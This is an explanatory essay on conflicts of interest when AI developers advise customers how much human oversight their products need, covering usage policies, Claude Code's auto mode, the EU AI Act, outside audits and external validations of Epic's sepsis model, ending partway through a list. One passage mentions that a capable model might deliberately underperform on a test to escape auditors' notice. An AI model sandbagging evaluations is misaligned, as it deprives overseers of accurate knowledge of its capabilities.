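# Conflicts of interest when AI developers advise on how much oversight their products need

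## What developers advise, and why their interest matters

Companies that build AI products usually tell their customers how closely people need to watch those products. The advice appears in usage policies, instruction manuals, safety reports and default settings, and a buyer who has never used the product may have little other information. The companies have a conflict of interest because they gain or lose depending on what they advise.

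Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets the terms on which customers may use its Claude models. If a hospital or bank uses Claude to recommend a diagnosis, a change of medication or a loan decision, a "qualified person" must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone relies on it. That person needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the recommendation. The reviewer also "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result. An earlier version of the terms placed that responsibility on the customer's business. Both versions protect patients and borrowers, and make someone other than Anthropic responsible for mistakes.

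Anthropic has moved the other way with its programming tool, Claude Code. In March 2026 the default, which the company described as "purposefully conservative", still required a person to approve every file the tool wrote and every command it ran. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an alternative in which Claude makes these decisions itself while safeguards monitor its actions. Later that year the company made auto mode the default on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The company cites its own research and that of several third parties, which suggests that auto mode is safer than the way a typical user handles the prompts.

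Both pieces of advice may be right. Refusing a loan and editing a computer file are different things, and a prompt offers no protection if nobody reads it. But the comparison is with a typical user, so it is of little use to a firm whose staff do read the prompts. The two positions are also in some tension, because the medical rule works only if people review carefully when asked to, while the case for auto mode rests on evidence that many of them don't. Anthropic stands to benefit from both, since the first reduces its responsibility in hospitals and the second makes its product more convenient for programmers. A customer cannot tell from the advice alone how much those benefits influenced it.

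### The terms

The *developer* is the company that builds an AI model or product and writes its documentation (called the "provider" in EU law). The *deployer* is the hospital, bank, firm or agency that uses the product. A bank that builds its own credit model is both. *Deployment guidance* is everything the developer says about where, how and under what supervision customers should use the product. The *control level* is the amount of human review, monitoring or restriction applied to a product in use. A *safeguard* is a single measure that limits harm, such as a filter, a monitor or an access restriction. Anthropic's guidance for auto mode reduces human review and relies on a safeguard, an automatic check on the tool's actions, to compensate.

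Developers publish much of their guidance in model cards and system cards. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the *model card* in 2019 as a short standard document giving a model's intended use, data, test results and limits. A *system card* is the longer safety report that an AI company publishes when it releases a major model. The developer writes the card and decides what goes into it. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, warn that even a rigorous test can mislead if a company reports it selectively, and that developers have a "vested interest" in good results. They studied 20 evaluation reports, some from developers and some from outside organisations, on *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They scored each report on how fully it described the circumstances of the evaluation. Seventeen of the 20 gave no information about who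 selected the evaluators or who paid them. The scores measure reporting rather than the quality of the tests, so a sound evaluation could score badly, though readers would have no way of knowing it was sound.

### What a conflict of interest is

A conflict of interest exists when someone who has to make a professional judgement also has a secondary interest that could bias it. A developer has to judge how much supervision its product needs, and its secondary interest is usually money, though it could also be reputation or a wish to avoid regulators. The developer has this conflict when it writes the guidance, even if the guidance turns out to be entirely correct, so pointing out the conflict is not an accusation of wrongdoing.

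Bias from a conflict of interest differs from both fraud and honest error. In fraud, the developer knows that the product needs closer watching and says the opposite. In honest error, a team misjudges its product for reasons unrelated to sales, such as having tested it on younger patients than its customers treat. Over many products, one would expect some honest errors to lead to too much oversight and others to too little. Errors that come from an interest lean in one direction, even though the people who make them can be sincere.

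The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, supports this point about sincerity with an example from medicine. A 1999 comparison of research reports on new cancer drugs found that 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that anyone lied. Companies may have paid for studies of drugs they already had good reason to believe in, or researchers may have decided unclear cases in the sponsor's favour. Someone with a single favourable report from a drug company can't tell which of these happened, and neither can a hospital with a single favourable report from a software company.

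### How a layperson can weigh interested advice

*Interested testimony* is a statement by someone who gains or loses depending on whether others believe it. Goldman asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, given that the layperson cannot judge the subject itself. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by third parties, including credentials
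- signs of interest or bias
- the experts' track records

His rule on interests is that if a listener has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, no evidence of bias in the rival, and nothing else to go on, the listener is justified in trusting the rival more.

A buyer of AI can use the rule only if there is another expert to compare with the developer. Often the developer is the only party that has tested the product at any length, and those who offer a second opinion may be competitors or consultants with something of their own to sell. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero discusses this harder situation, in which all the experts may have interests that differ from the listener's, or the listener doesn't know which of them do. He suspects that listeners are usually in this situation.

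Counting endorsements helps less than one might hope, and Goldman uses a little probability theory to show why. Let H be the claim that a product is safe with only occasional human checks. How far an endorsement of H should move a listener depends on a ratio:

P(endorsement, if H is true) / P(endorsement, if H is false)

Suppose a second expert is just as likely to agree with the first when a claim is false as when it is true. Then the likelihood ratio for both opinions together equals the ratio for the first alone, so the second opinion adds no evidence. Similarly, if a reseller, a journalist and a consultant all took their view from the same system card, their three opinions provide no more evidence than one.

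The same ratio shows what an interest does to a single statement. Take some invented numbers. A disinterested tester endorses H nine times in ten when it is true and one time in ten when it is false. The ratio is 9, and a listener who began at even odds should end up 90% confident. A developer with a product to sell might also endorse H nine times in ten when it is true, but six times in ten when it is false. Now the ratio is 1.5 and the same listener gets only to 60%. None of those six endorsements has to be a lie, since a hopeful choice of test data would be enough. (Economists' formal models of biased advice go further and let the speaker anticipate the discount.)

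A *statement against interest* is an admission that harms the speaker's own interests, and so deserves more weight than a favourable claim. For example, a developer might report that its diagnostic software misses most cases in children, and lose children's hospitals as customers. The probability that it would publish this if it were false is close to zero, so the report is strong evidence.

Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence. People who can't predict an eclipse can still look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. Similarly, once a deployer has used a product for a year and counted its errors, laypeople can check the developer's forecast of how often it would err. The first buyers have to decide without this record, and a major update to the model can make the old record a poor guide to the new version.

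### The interest pulls both ways

Developers' advice would be easy to discount if it always leaned towards too little oversight. Developers do have a commercial reason to lean that way. Buyers often want AI to save skilled people's time, so a product is harder to sell if a doctor has to check every output. Anthropic named inconvenience as a drawback of its own conservative default, because a customer who gets frequent requests for approval can't start a large task "and walk away".

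But advising close supervision can also benefit a developer. It can shift blame to the user, as the rule about the qualified person tends to do. It can also help a product avoid regulation. In the United States, some software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from the medical-device rules if a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A warning can also serve as advertising, because a company that declares its model too good at hacking for general release is also telling customers and investors that the model is very capable.

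A developer can recommend caution without acting against its own interest, so it helps to ask who pays for the caution. If a developer writes that a professional must review every output, the deployer pays the professional. The developer may lose some sales, but perhaps not many if its marketing still promises to save time and its customers don't take the review very seriously. Admitting that the product failed on a particular group of patients hurts the developer more and is harder to explain as strategy. The specific, damaging parts of a system card should therefore carry more weight than its general appeals for human judgement.

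A developer may also control the exceptions to its use restrictions. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers where, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract and the safeguards adequately address the potential harms. There may be good reasons for such contracts, but Anthropic is making this judgement about its own sales.

### The advisory role in EU law

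The EU has written the developer's advisory role into law. Its AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring and many medical devices. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy deployers can expect, the known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, and the measures for human oversight.

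Article 14 of the European Commission's text covers those oversight measures. Oversight must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. The provider chooses the measures, and can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output.

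*Article 26*, also from the European Commission, gives the advice legal force by requiring deployers to use the system according to the instructions and monitor it on that basis. A deployer with reason to think that following the instructions creates a risk must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor. But it would first have to notice the risk, and the provider's instructions shape its monitoring. Banks are a partial exception because they can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of financial law.

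Relying on the developer makes sense because it knows the design and has run the tests. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, trace this reliance to European product-safety law, which focuses on whoever provides the product. They think this focus suits automation bias poorly, because the provider controls the interface and instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and other conditions that also make people over-rely on a machine. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a matter of adding a notice. They also describe an incentive for providers to overcorrect by designing a system to present its output as doubtful, which could lead reviewers to reject too much of it. The wrong rejections would then harm the deployer and the people whose cases the reviewers decide. The paper infers these risks from incentives because no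 provider has yet had to comply.

None of these duties applies as of December 2026. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but in June the Parliament and the Council postponed them by adopting an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards they were supposed to produce for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

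The delay also leaves some systems exempt after it ends. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that Annex III systems on the market before the December 2027 date come under the rules only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that buys a credit model today might therefore never receive Article 13 instructions for it.

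### Three settings

Some hospital software warns of a dangerous infection, reads scans or suggests a treatment. Hospitals can compare the developer's accuracy figures with what later happened to their own patients.

Credit-scoring models estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, and lenders use them to grant, refuse or price loans. The deployer is often a bank that has its own specialists in checking models and answers to a financial supervisor.

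The developer of a frontier model advises on its own conduct as well as its customers', since it decides which safeguards the model needs before release. It then reports in a system card how well those safeguards worked.

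## Three views on how far to trust the developer

People hold roughly three views on how to handle this conflict of interest. Some would mostly rely on the developer, since nobody else knows the product as well. Others would have the developer publish what it knows in a standard form and let each deployer set its own level of control. Others want someone other than the developer to check. Many people combine these views. OpenAI, for example, has argued that developers are sometimes better placed than outsiders to run the hardest safety tests, but it also pays outside organisations to test its models. In September 2026 it backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

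### Relying on the developer

The developer knows what data went into the model, which tests the model failed and which faults the engineers fixed. Outsiders mostly see much less. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, favours independent checks. Yet *Independent Evaluations*, a chapter of its March 2024 report on AI accountability, describes companies' internal evaluations as "more mature and robust" at that time than independent ones.

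Some tests also need equipment that few outsiders have. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the example of gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. Users can also retrain the model, so its built-in safeguards may not last. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious person could retrain gpt-oss to reach what the company's safety policy calls "High" capability in areas such as biology or hacking, so its researchers did the retraining themselves and measured the result.

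Over several weeks, OpenAI gave outside reviewers records of the model's test runs and details of the retraining, and collected their recommendations, but did not ask them to repeat the experiment. Some of the recommendations changed the final experiment. OpenAI published a list of those it had adopted, with its reasons for rejecting the others. It calls this process a *methodology review* and argues that it was more useful here than an independent evaluation, because few organisations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise for large worst-case experiments. An outside team with too little computing power might have failed to make the model dangerous, and that result would not have shown what a well-equipped attacker could do.

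This is a good argument about one kind of test, but it depends on a shortage that developers could ease, for instance by lending outsiders computing power. The reviewers also had to trust that OpenAI's staff had run the experiments correctly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that a methodology review cannot catch errors that only emerge when someone runs the test.

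The Forum gives three purposes for bringing in outsiders:

- *Confirmation* means examining the developer's own work. Outsiders may rerun some of its tests, review its methods, or check whether the results support its conclusion that the model is safe enough.
- *Robustness* means testing the same safety claims with different methods, which the outsiders choose. They may also attack the safeguards as a criminal would.
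- *Supplementation* means adding skills or staff that the developer lacks. A biosecurity specialist might help it design a test of whether a model could assist with a biological weapon.

Robustness work comes closest to a second opinion. A confirming reviewer works within the developer's framework and could agree that the company had met its own requirements without asking whether they were strict enough. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from dangerous capability levels, and that models near those levels might benefit from robustness work too. It leaves the choice to the developer and says that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes.

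Developers also have secrets to protect. Rivals could copy their training methods, and criminals could use a detailed description of a safeguard to get around it. OpenAI has its outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. These aims are reasonable, but a company could also use its power of approval to hold back a finding it disliked. The need for secrecy explains why outsiders know less than the developer, but it doesn't make the developer's account more reliable.

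None of this requires developers to be unusually honest, because misleading customers can be expensive. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) expects frontier developers to depend heavily on their reputations when they sell to companies, especially in regulated industries. Lawsuits could have a similar effect. In its comments on proposals for California, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank, favours liability partly because it leaves the choice of precautions to AI companies, which are "often best positioned to identify cost-effective risk mitigation strategies". A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for those strategies.

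A regulator would hardly need to judge a developer's advice if those pressures worked well, but they depend on customers noticing bad advice and on courts making the developer pay for it. Programmers will soon notice if a tool deletes their files, while a hospital may never learn which patients its software missed.

### Publishing the evidence and letting deployers decide

Supporters of disclosure point out that the right level of oversight depends on circumstances the developer doesn't know. Suppose a program for reading chest scans misses five cancers in every hundred. A hospital where a radiologist reads every scan anyway might use it as an extra check, while a clinic with no radiologist might decide not to use it at all. Both need to know the miss rate and which patients the developer measured it on, but neither needs the developer's opinion on how much supervision is enough.

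Asking the developer for a miss rate instead of advice about supervision reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Advice is a judgement, so the developer can slant it without saying anything false, whereas another hospital can measure the miss rate again to check it. The developer can still choose flattering test data, but if it has to describe the data, a careful reader can see, for example, that it tested only on younger patients.

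In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describe the underlying difficulty well, although they favour a different remedy. They write that developers market tools that "they themselves cannot possibly test and validate in all uses". Deployers know their own use but may be too far from the design to foresee how the tool could go wrong. Giving deployers some of the developer's knowledge through publication is easier than teaching the developer about every hospital and bank.

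Using a standard form matters as much as publishing the report. Model cards were an early attempt at a standard form. If developers can choose what to include, no two reports will be comparable. If every report has a space for performance on children, buyers can see when a developer has left it empty. Researchers and journalists can also compare products without asking anyone's permission, and small deployers can benefit from their work.

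Developers may gain from disclosure too. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that documenting and disclosing how a company manages risk can make frontier AI both safer and cheaper to develop. Part of its argument concerns negligence law. US courts ask whether a company acted reasonably, which is not always the same as doing what its competitors do. A voluntary standard, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, can therefore influence a court's decision even though no statute requires companies to follow it. A developer could use records of its compliance in its defence, though an injured person could presumably use the same records to show where the company had fallen short.

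Disclosure also makes it fairer to divide responsibility by contract. The Institute for Law and AI would give developers and users wide freedom to agree on who is liable for what, and sees this freedom and information sharing as complementary. Many suppliers ask hospitals to accept responsibility for a program's mistakes, but a hospital can't sensibly do so without knowing how common those mistakes are. The Institute makes an exception for harm to third parties, who never signed the contract. This exception could cover many of the people AI affects, including patients and loan applicants.

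Industry's main objection is that compulsory publication could weaken companies' self-assessments; BSA, a software trade association, told the NTIA that companies would be less thorough and find fewer problems. BSA has an interest in making this argument because its members would rather not publish, but a company that must disclose every fault it finds does have a reason to stop looking. Rules could reduce the problem by specifying which tests a developer must run. They would help less with faults that the rule-writers did not anticipate, which may be the ones a developer's own engineers are best able to find.

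### Having someone else check

The NTIA concluded that self-assessment was valuable but unlikely to be enough. It reasoned that companies may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, and that other fields have needed independent evaluation to check what managers say about their own work. It added that the public is more likely to trust results from someone without a stake in them. The engineering association IEEE commented to the agency that letting developers certify their own software was "a clear conflict of interest".

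The agency expected self-assessments to be the starting point for many independent evaluations. It suggested that auditors ask whether the system is fit for its purpose in the setting where people will use it, whether its performance and controls match the developer's claims, and whether someone with enough authority, and no direct part in developing or operating the system, has reviewed it internally. The last question covers the company as well as the software, because a product can pass every test even if the people who would have to report a later fault have no power to delay a release.

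In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors use confidential information to verify frontier developers' claims about safety and security, and compare the companies' practices with relevant standards. They set out four levels of assurance, depending on how much the auditor takes on trust.

Their central claim is that public documents can't close the gap between what developers know and what everyone else knows. A reader of a system card usually can't tell exactly how the company ran a test, whether the result would hold in other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. More detail would help, but some details should stay confidential, and many others mean little to non-specialists. Companies in other industries have long dealt with this by showing confidential records to auditors, who then publish their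 conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues also expect public information to become less useful. Companies may use their most dangerous models only internally, where outsiders can't test them. Because criminals and hostile governments already misuse AI, developers may publish less about how their safeguards work. More complex systems will be harder to understand from their final output alone. A capable model might also deliberately do badly on a test, and an auditor without access to its internal workings could miss this.

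The case rests partly on conflict of interest and partly on honest mistakes. A team that has worked together for months may stop voicing doubts, and outsiders can bring expertise that it lacks. The case also includes commercial pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or approve a product early to meet a release date. Tests by two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. These tests show that outsiders can find problems the developer missed, but there are too few known cases to tell how often they would.

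There is also an economic argument for credible audits. A careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety, which puts the careful developer at a disadvantage if buyers can't tell them apart. A credible audit would let the careful developer prove that it had done the work, and the careless one could no longer get the same benefit from a well-written document.

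The paper has nearly 50 authors, and some of them work for organisations that could gain if its advice were followed. METR and Apollo Research test frontier models, and the AI Underwriting Company has proposed an insurance standard for AI. Their advice also deserves less weight because of that interest. This matters less here than it would for a safety claim, because readers can check most of the paper's reasoning without private knowledge.

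Tests run by outsiders can still be inaccurate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains "notoriously difficult to construct evaluations that reliably measure" what assessors want to know. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Developers face these difficulties too, but they have more data and more chances to repeat a test.

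The best arrangement may therefore vary from test to test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) offers nine criteria for deciding who should design an evaluation. The first step is to identify which organisations are capable of designing it, and the second is to decide which of those are suitable. The options range from a government agency to the AI company itself. On this approach, a developer might keep the job of designing a test that needs its skills and deep access to its model, if its interest in a good result can be managed. It would have a weaker claim to design a test that a university could design equally well.

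### Who should do the checking

People who want outside checks disagree about who should choose and pay the auditor. In the simplest arrangement, the developer hires the auditor, as companies do for their accounts. Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing under public oversight. They accept that the developer will often pay, at least for now, and propose rules to limit the conflict of interest. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. They would also work on standard terms, so that a developer could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditors and AI companies would have to wait before starting the new job.

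Accounting gives some reason to worry about this model. Enron and Wirecard both collapsed after auditors had approved their accounts, and Brundage and colleagues take such failures as a warning about auditors who get most of their income from a few large clients. Auditors of frontier AI could end up in the same position, because there are only a handful of large developers to audit.

#### Regulatory markets

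Hadfield and Clark would have the government license whoever checks the developer. They think direct regulation of AI has a technical deficit, because legislators and officials can't turn broad aims into technical rules quickly enough. They also think leaving the rules to industry creates a democratic deficit, because how much risk to accept in return for a useful product is a question of values, and voters have no control over the engineers who would be answering it.

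Under their proposal, the government sets the required outcome, which might be a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars or a principle such as keeping discrimination out of hiring. Private regulators develop ways to achieve the outcome and apply for licences. Every company in the market must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose among them and switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on leniency, because the government audits their results and can suspend or revoke the licence of any that fall short.

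They apply the idea to the risk that someone might use a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would decide which companies to license. To qualify, a testing company would need methods that justified high confidence that a model did not make it easier for terrorists to produce certain toxins, even if the terrorists used the best available techniques to get round its safeguards. The experts would keep re-examining the licence holders and make the requirement more specific as they learned more.

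The hope is that people will invest in better methods of checking AI if they can sell them. Engineers who now work on safety inside AI companies could leave to start their own businesses. The government would also have less to supervise, perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

Hadfield and Clark warn that a private regulator might help its customers cheat in order to keep them, and that only a government willing and able to revoke licences could prevent this. They cite the credit rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis had no formal government oversight and were legally protected from liability for their mistakes. They also say that competition among regulators would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies were developing a particular kind of AI. This complicates their own example, because very few companies develop frontier models. A testing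 company that lost one of them as a customer could lose much of its income.

#### Private governance

Ball's proposal borrows from theirs, but joining would be voluntary for developers. When he wrote it, he was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that later turned his idea into model legislation. A government commission would license private bodies, which would set safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that others caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model.

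The legal protection is meant to persuade developers to join, but Ball also thinks lawsuits are a poor way to deal with misuse. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the telephone company, and he sees AI as a similar general-purpose technology. Liability for negligence depends on what harm a company could reasonably have foreseen, and almost any human action is a foreseeable use of intelligence. He adds that lawyers have an incentive to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the one most at fault, and that judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would end up setting its safety standards.

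Ball's scheme has an unusual defence against lenient certifiers. If the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every developer it certified loses legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lenient. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and would reserve it for serious misconduct. But there are so few frontier developers that revoking one licence might expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, and a commission could be very reluctant to do it.

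He also recognises that many qualified staff would come from AI companies and might still own shares in them. He suggests that certifiers could require staff to sell those shares, keep recent industry employees off their own boards and limit the proportion of staff with an industry background. In September 2026 California adopted a framework for such certifiers, now called independent verification organisations, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

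#### Insurers and governments

Critics think a licence leaves the main problem in place. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically still choose and pay the organisation that certifies them. It proposes compulsory liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk would lose money by underestimating it. But according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers can't tell whether the controls a customer claims to have actually exist. An insurer might therefore still need an auditor to check them before it could judge the risk.

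A government agency doesn't depend on developers for its income, and it may have access to classified knowledge about weapons that private testers lack. The European think tank interface wants public funding for a market in outside assessments, and it also wants EU governments to consider expanding their own capacity to evaluate models. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough experts or keep up with the technology, and they would rather not give one institution so much power over AI. They want governments to set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones.

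### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts. If developers' accuracy claims usually hold up when others measure the same thing, outside checks take time and money for little benefit. If the claims are usually too favourable, buyers have a reason to discount them, so the direction of the errors matters as well as their size. Accuracy claims are the easiest to test this way. A claim that safeguards would stop a rare catastrophe is much harder to check, because a long period without a catastrophe could also mean that nobody has tried to cause one.

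Perfect measurements still wouldn't determine who sets the standard. Two people can agree that a credit model wrongly rejects 4% of good borrowers and disagree about whether a bank should use it. Relying on the developer tends to leave that decision with the developer. Disclosure gives the decision to the deployer, whose interests may also differ from the borrower's. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to decide. Even an independent auditor doesn't settle the question by checking a company only against its own policy.

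The case for disclosure also depends on what readers do with the information. Buyers need to find and understand the important parts, and be able to change how they supervise the product or choose another one. A large bank may be able to do this, but a small clinic with only one available supplier may learn that its software is unreliable and have no alternative. Disclosure could still help if experts read the documents on everyone's behalf, or if developers improved their products to have something better to report.

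Supporters of outside checks need evidence that a checker can stay independent of a company that pays it. OpenAI says it offers payment to all its outside assessors and never ties payment to the results. This rules out the crudest kind of influence, but an assessor may still hope for another contract or early access to the next model. If such hopes noticeably soften reports, the method of payment matters more than the auditors' skill. Private auditing looks much more attractive if professional rules and the fear of losing a licence are enough to prevent this softening.

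All three views assume to some degree that somebody will face consequences for being wrong. Under current US law, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, developers are generally liable only if they failed to take well-established precautions, and the injured person must prove that those precautions would have prevented the harm. In a new field, few precautions are well established. Ball notes that the great majority of injury cases are dismissed or settled, so courts rarely establish what happened. He adds that only about half of the compensation reaches the victims, and he takes these facts as a reason to rely less on lawsuits. They also weaken the argument that developers will give honest advice for fear of being sued. Whether outside checkers face consequences for a mistake depends on whether anyone traces the harm back to their report, and on whether a regulator, a court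 or an insurance contract then makes them pay.

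## Do developers' accuracy claims hold up? Evidence from hospitals and Medicare

When a developer tells a hospital how accurately its program detects a dangerous infection, it is in effect giving advice on oversight. Nurses will act quickly on the program's alerts if they believe these are usually right, and may worry less about a patient it hasn't flagged if they believe it catches most cases. If the stated accuracy is too high, staff will probably supervise the program too little, even if the developer never recommends less supervision.

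Outsiders can check a developer's accuracy claims more easily than the rest of its advice, because hospitals eventually find out which patients were ill. In *external validation*, people who were not involved in developing a model test it on data that was not used to develop it. Researchers have done this several times for a program from Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems.

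### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's extreme response to infection. It is hard to recognise early, when treatment helps most. In 2018 Epic released a model that uses a patient's electronic record to estimate the risk of sepsis and alerts staff when its estimate is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They didn't count an alert as a success if it came after a clinician had intervened. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

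The *area under the curve* (AUC) describes how well a model ranks patients. Pick at random one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't. Ignoring ties, the AUC is the probability that the model gives the higher score to the patient with sepsis:

AUC = P(score of patient with sepsis > score of patient without sepsis)

At Michigan the model scored 0.63, meaning it ranked pairs correctly 63% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1.

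Staff see alerts rather than rankings, so two other measures matter more to them. *Sensitivity*, the share of true cases that set off an alert, was 33%. The model caught about 840 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed about 1,700. *Positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are correct, was 12%. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalisations, or nearly 7,000, and about 840 of these were sepsis cases. Staff who examined every patient the first time the model flagged them would find one case of sepsis for every eight patients.

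The false alarms waste time and may lead staff to ignore the alerts, but a ward might still accept doing eight quick examinations to find one case. The missed cases are more dangerous. Two-thirds of the patients with sepsis never set off an alert, so a ward that monitored patients less closely because it had the software would have been worse off than one that had never bought it.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to different definitions rather than to a calculation error by Epic. Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the start of each case to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh objects that hospitals bill inconsistently and that clinicians miss cases. Hospitals buy the model partly to find the cases their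 clinicians would miss, and Epic's method was poorly suited to measuring whether the model does this.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of adding up weighted risk factors, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Epic also stopped using billing codes and trained the new version on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ damage.

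Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic's own figure for the new version, which the researchers got from a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic, was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The researchers' results ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site.

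| Version | AUC reported by Epic | AUC measured by others |
|---|---|---|
| First (2018) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 in the 2021 Michigan study; 0.65–0.84 at the four systems studied by Wong and colleagues |
| Second (2022) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 at the same four systems |

Epic's claim for the second version therefore held up well, and two of the four systems got better results than Epic had reported. Even the first version reached an AUC of 0.84 at one of them. The 2021 result was a valid reason for concern at one hospital, but it did not predict performance well at some others. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier external tests of the first version had produced AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

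An accurate AUC is still little help in judging how much supervision a product needs. When Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the best AUC, 0.92, but about four in five flagged patients there did not have sepsis, because the condition is rare. Among 10,000 MetroHealth patients, about 180 would have sepsis, and the model would catch 108 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 4% of the other 9,820, or nearly 400 people.

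The right alert threshold also varied widely between hospitals. The model gives scores from 0 to 100, and catching 60% of cases took a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A single threshold for all hospitals would have been wrong for at least one of them, even if Epic had chosen it honestly. Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

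Many hospitals don't do this, and good evidence arrives slowly. Wong and colleagues describe this study as the first external validation of the second version across several centres, and it came more than three years after that version was released. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan paper, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version. This suggests that customers may not quickly punish a developer whose figures are too optimistic.

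### Choosing what to measure

If Epic's figures for the first version were correct under its own definition, the question is whether its interest influenced the choice of definition. An experiment at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, shows how much depends on that choice. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 patient visits, so that clinicians never saw the scores. They then marked the same scores against three accepted definitions of sepsis:

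- Under the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals' quality of care, 2,366 patients had sepsis and the AUC was 0.94.
- Under Sepsis-3, 5,832 patients had sepsis and the AUC was 0.89.
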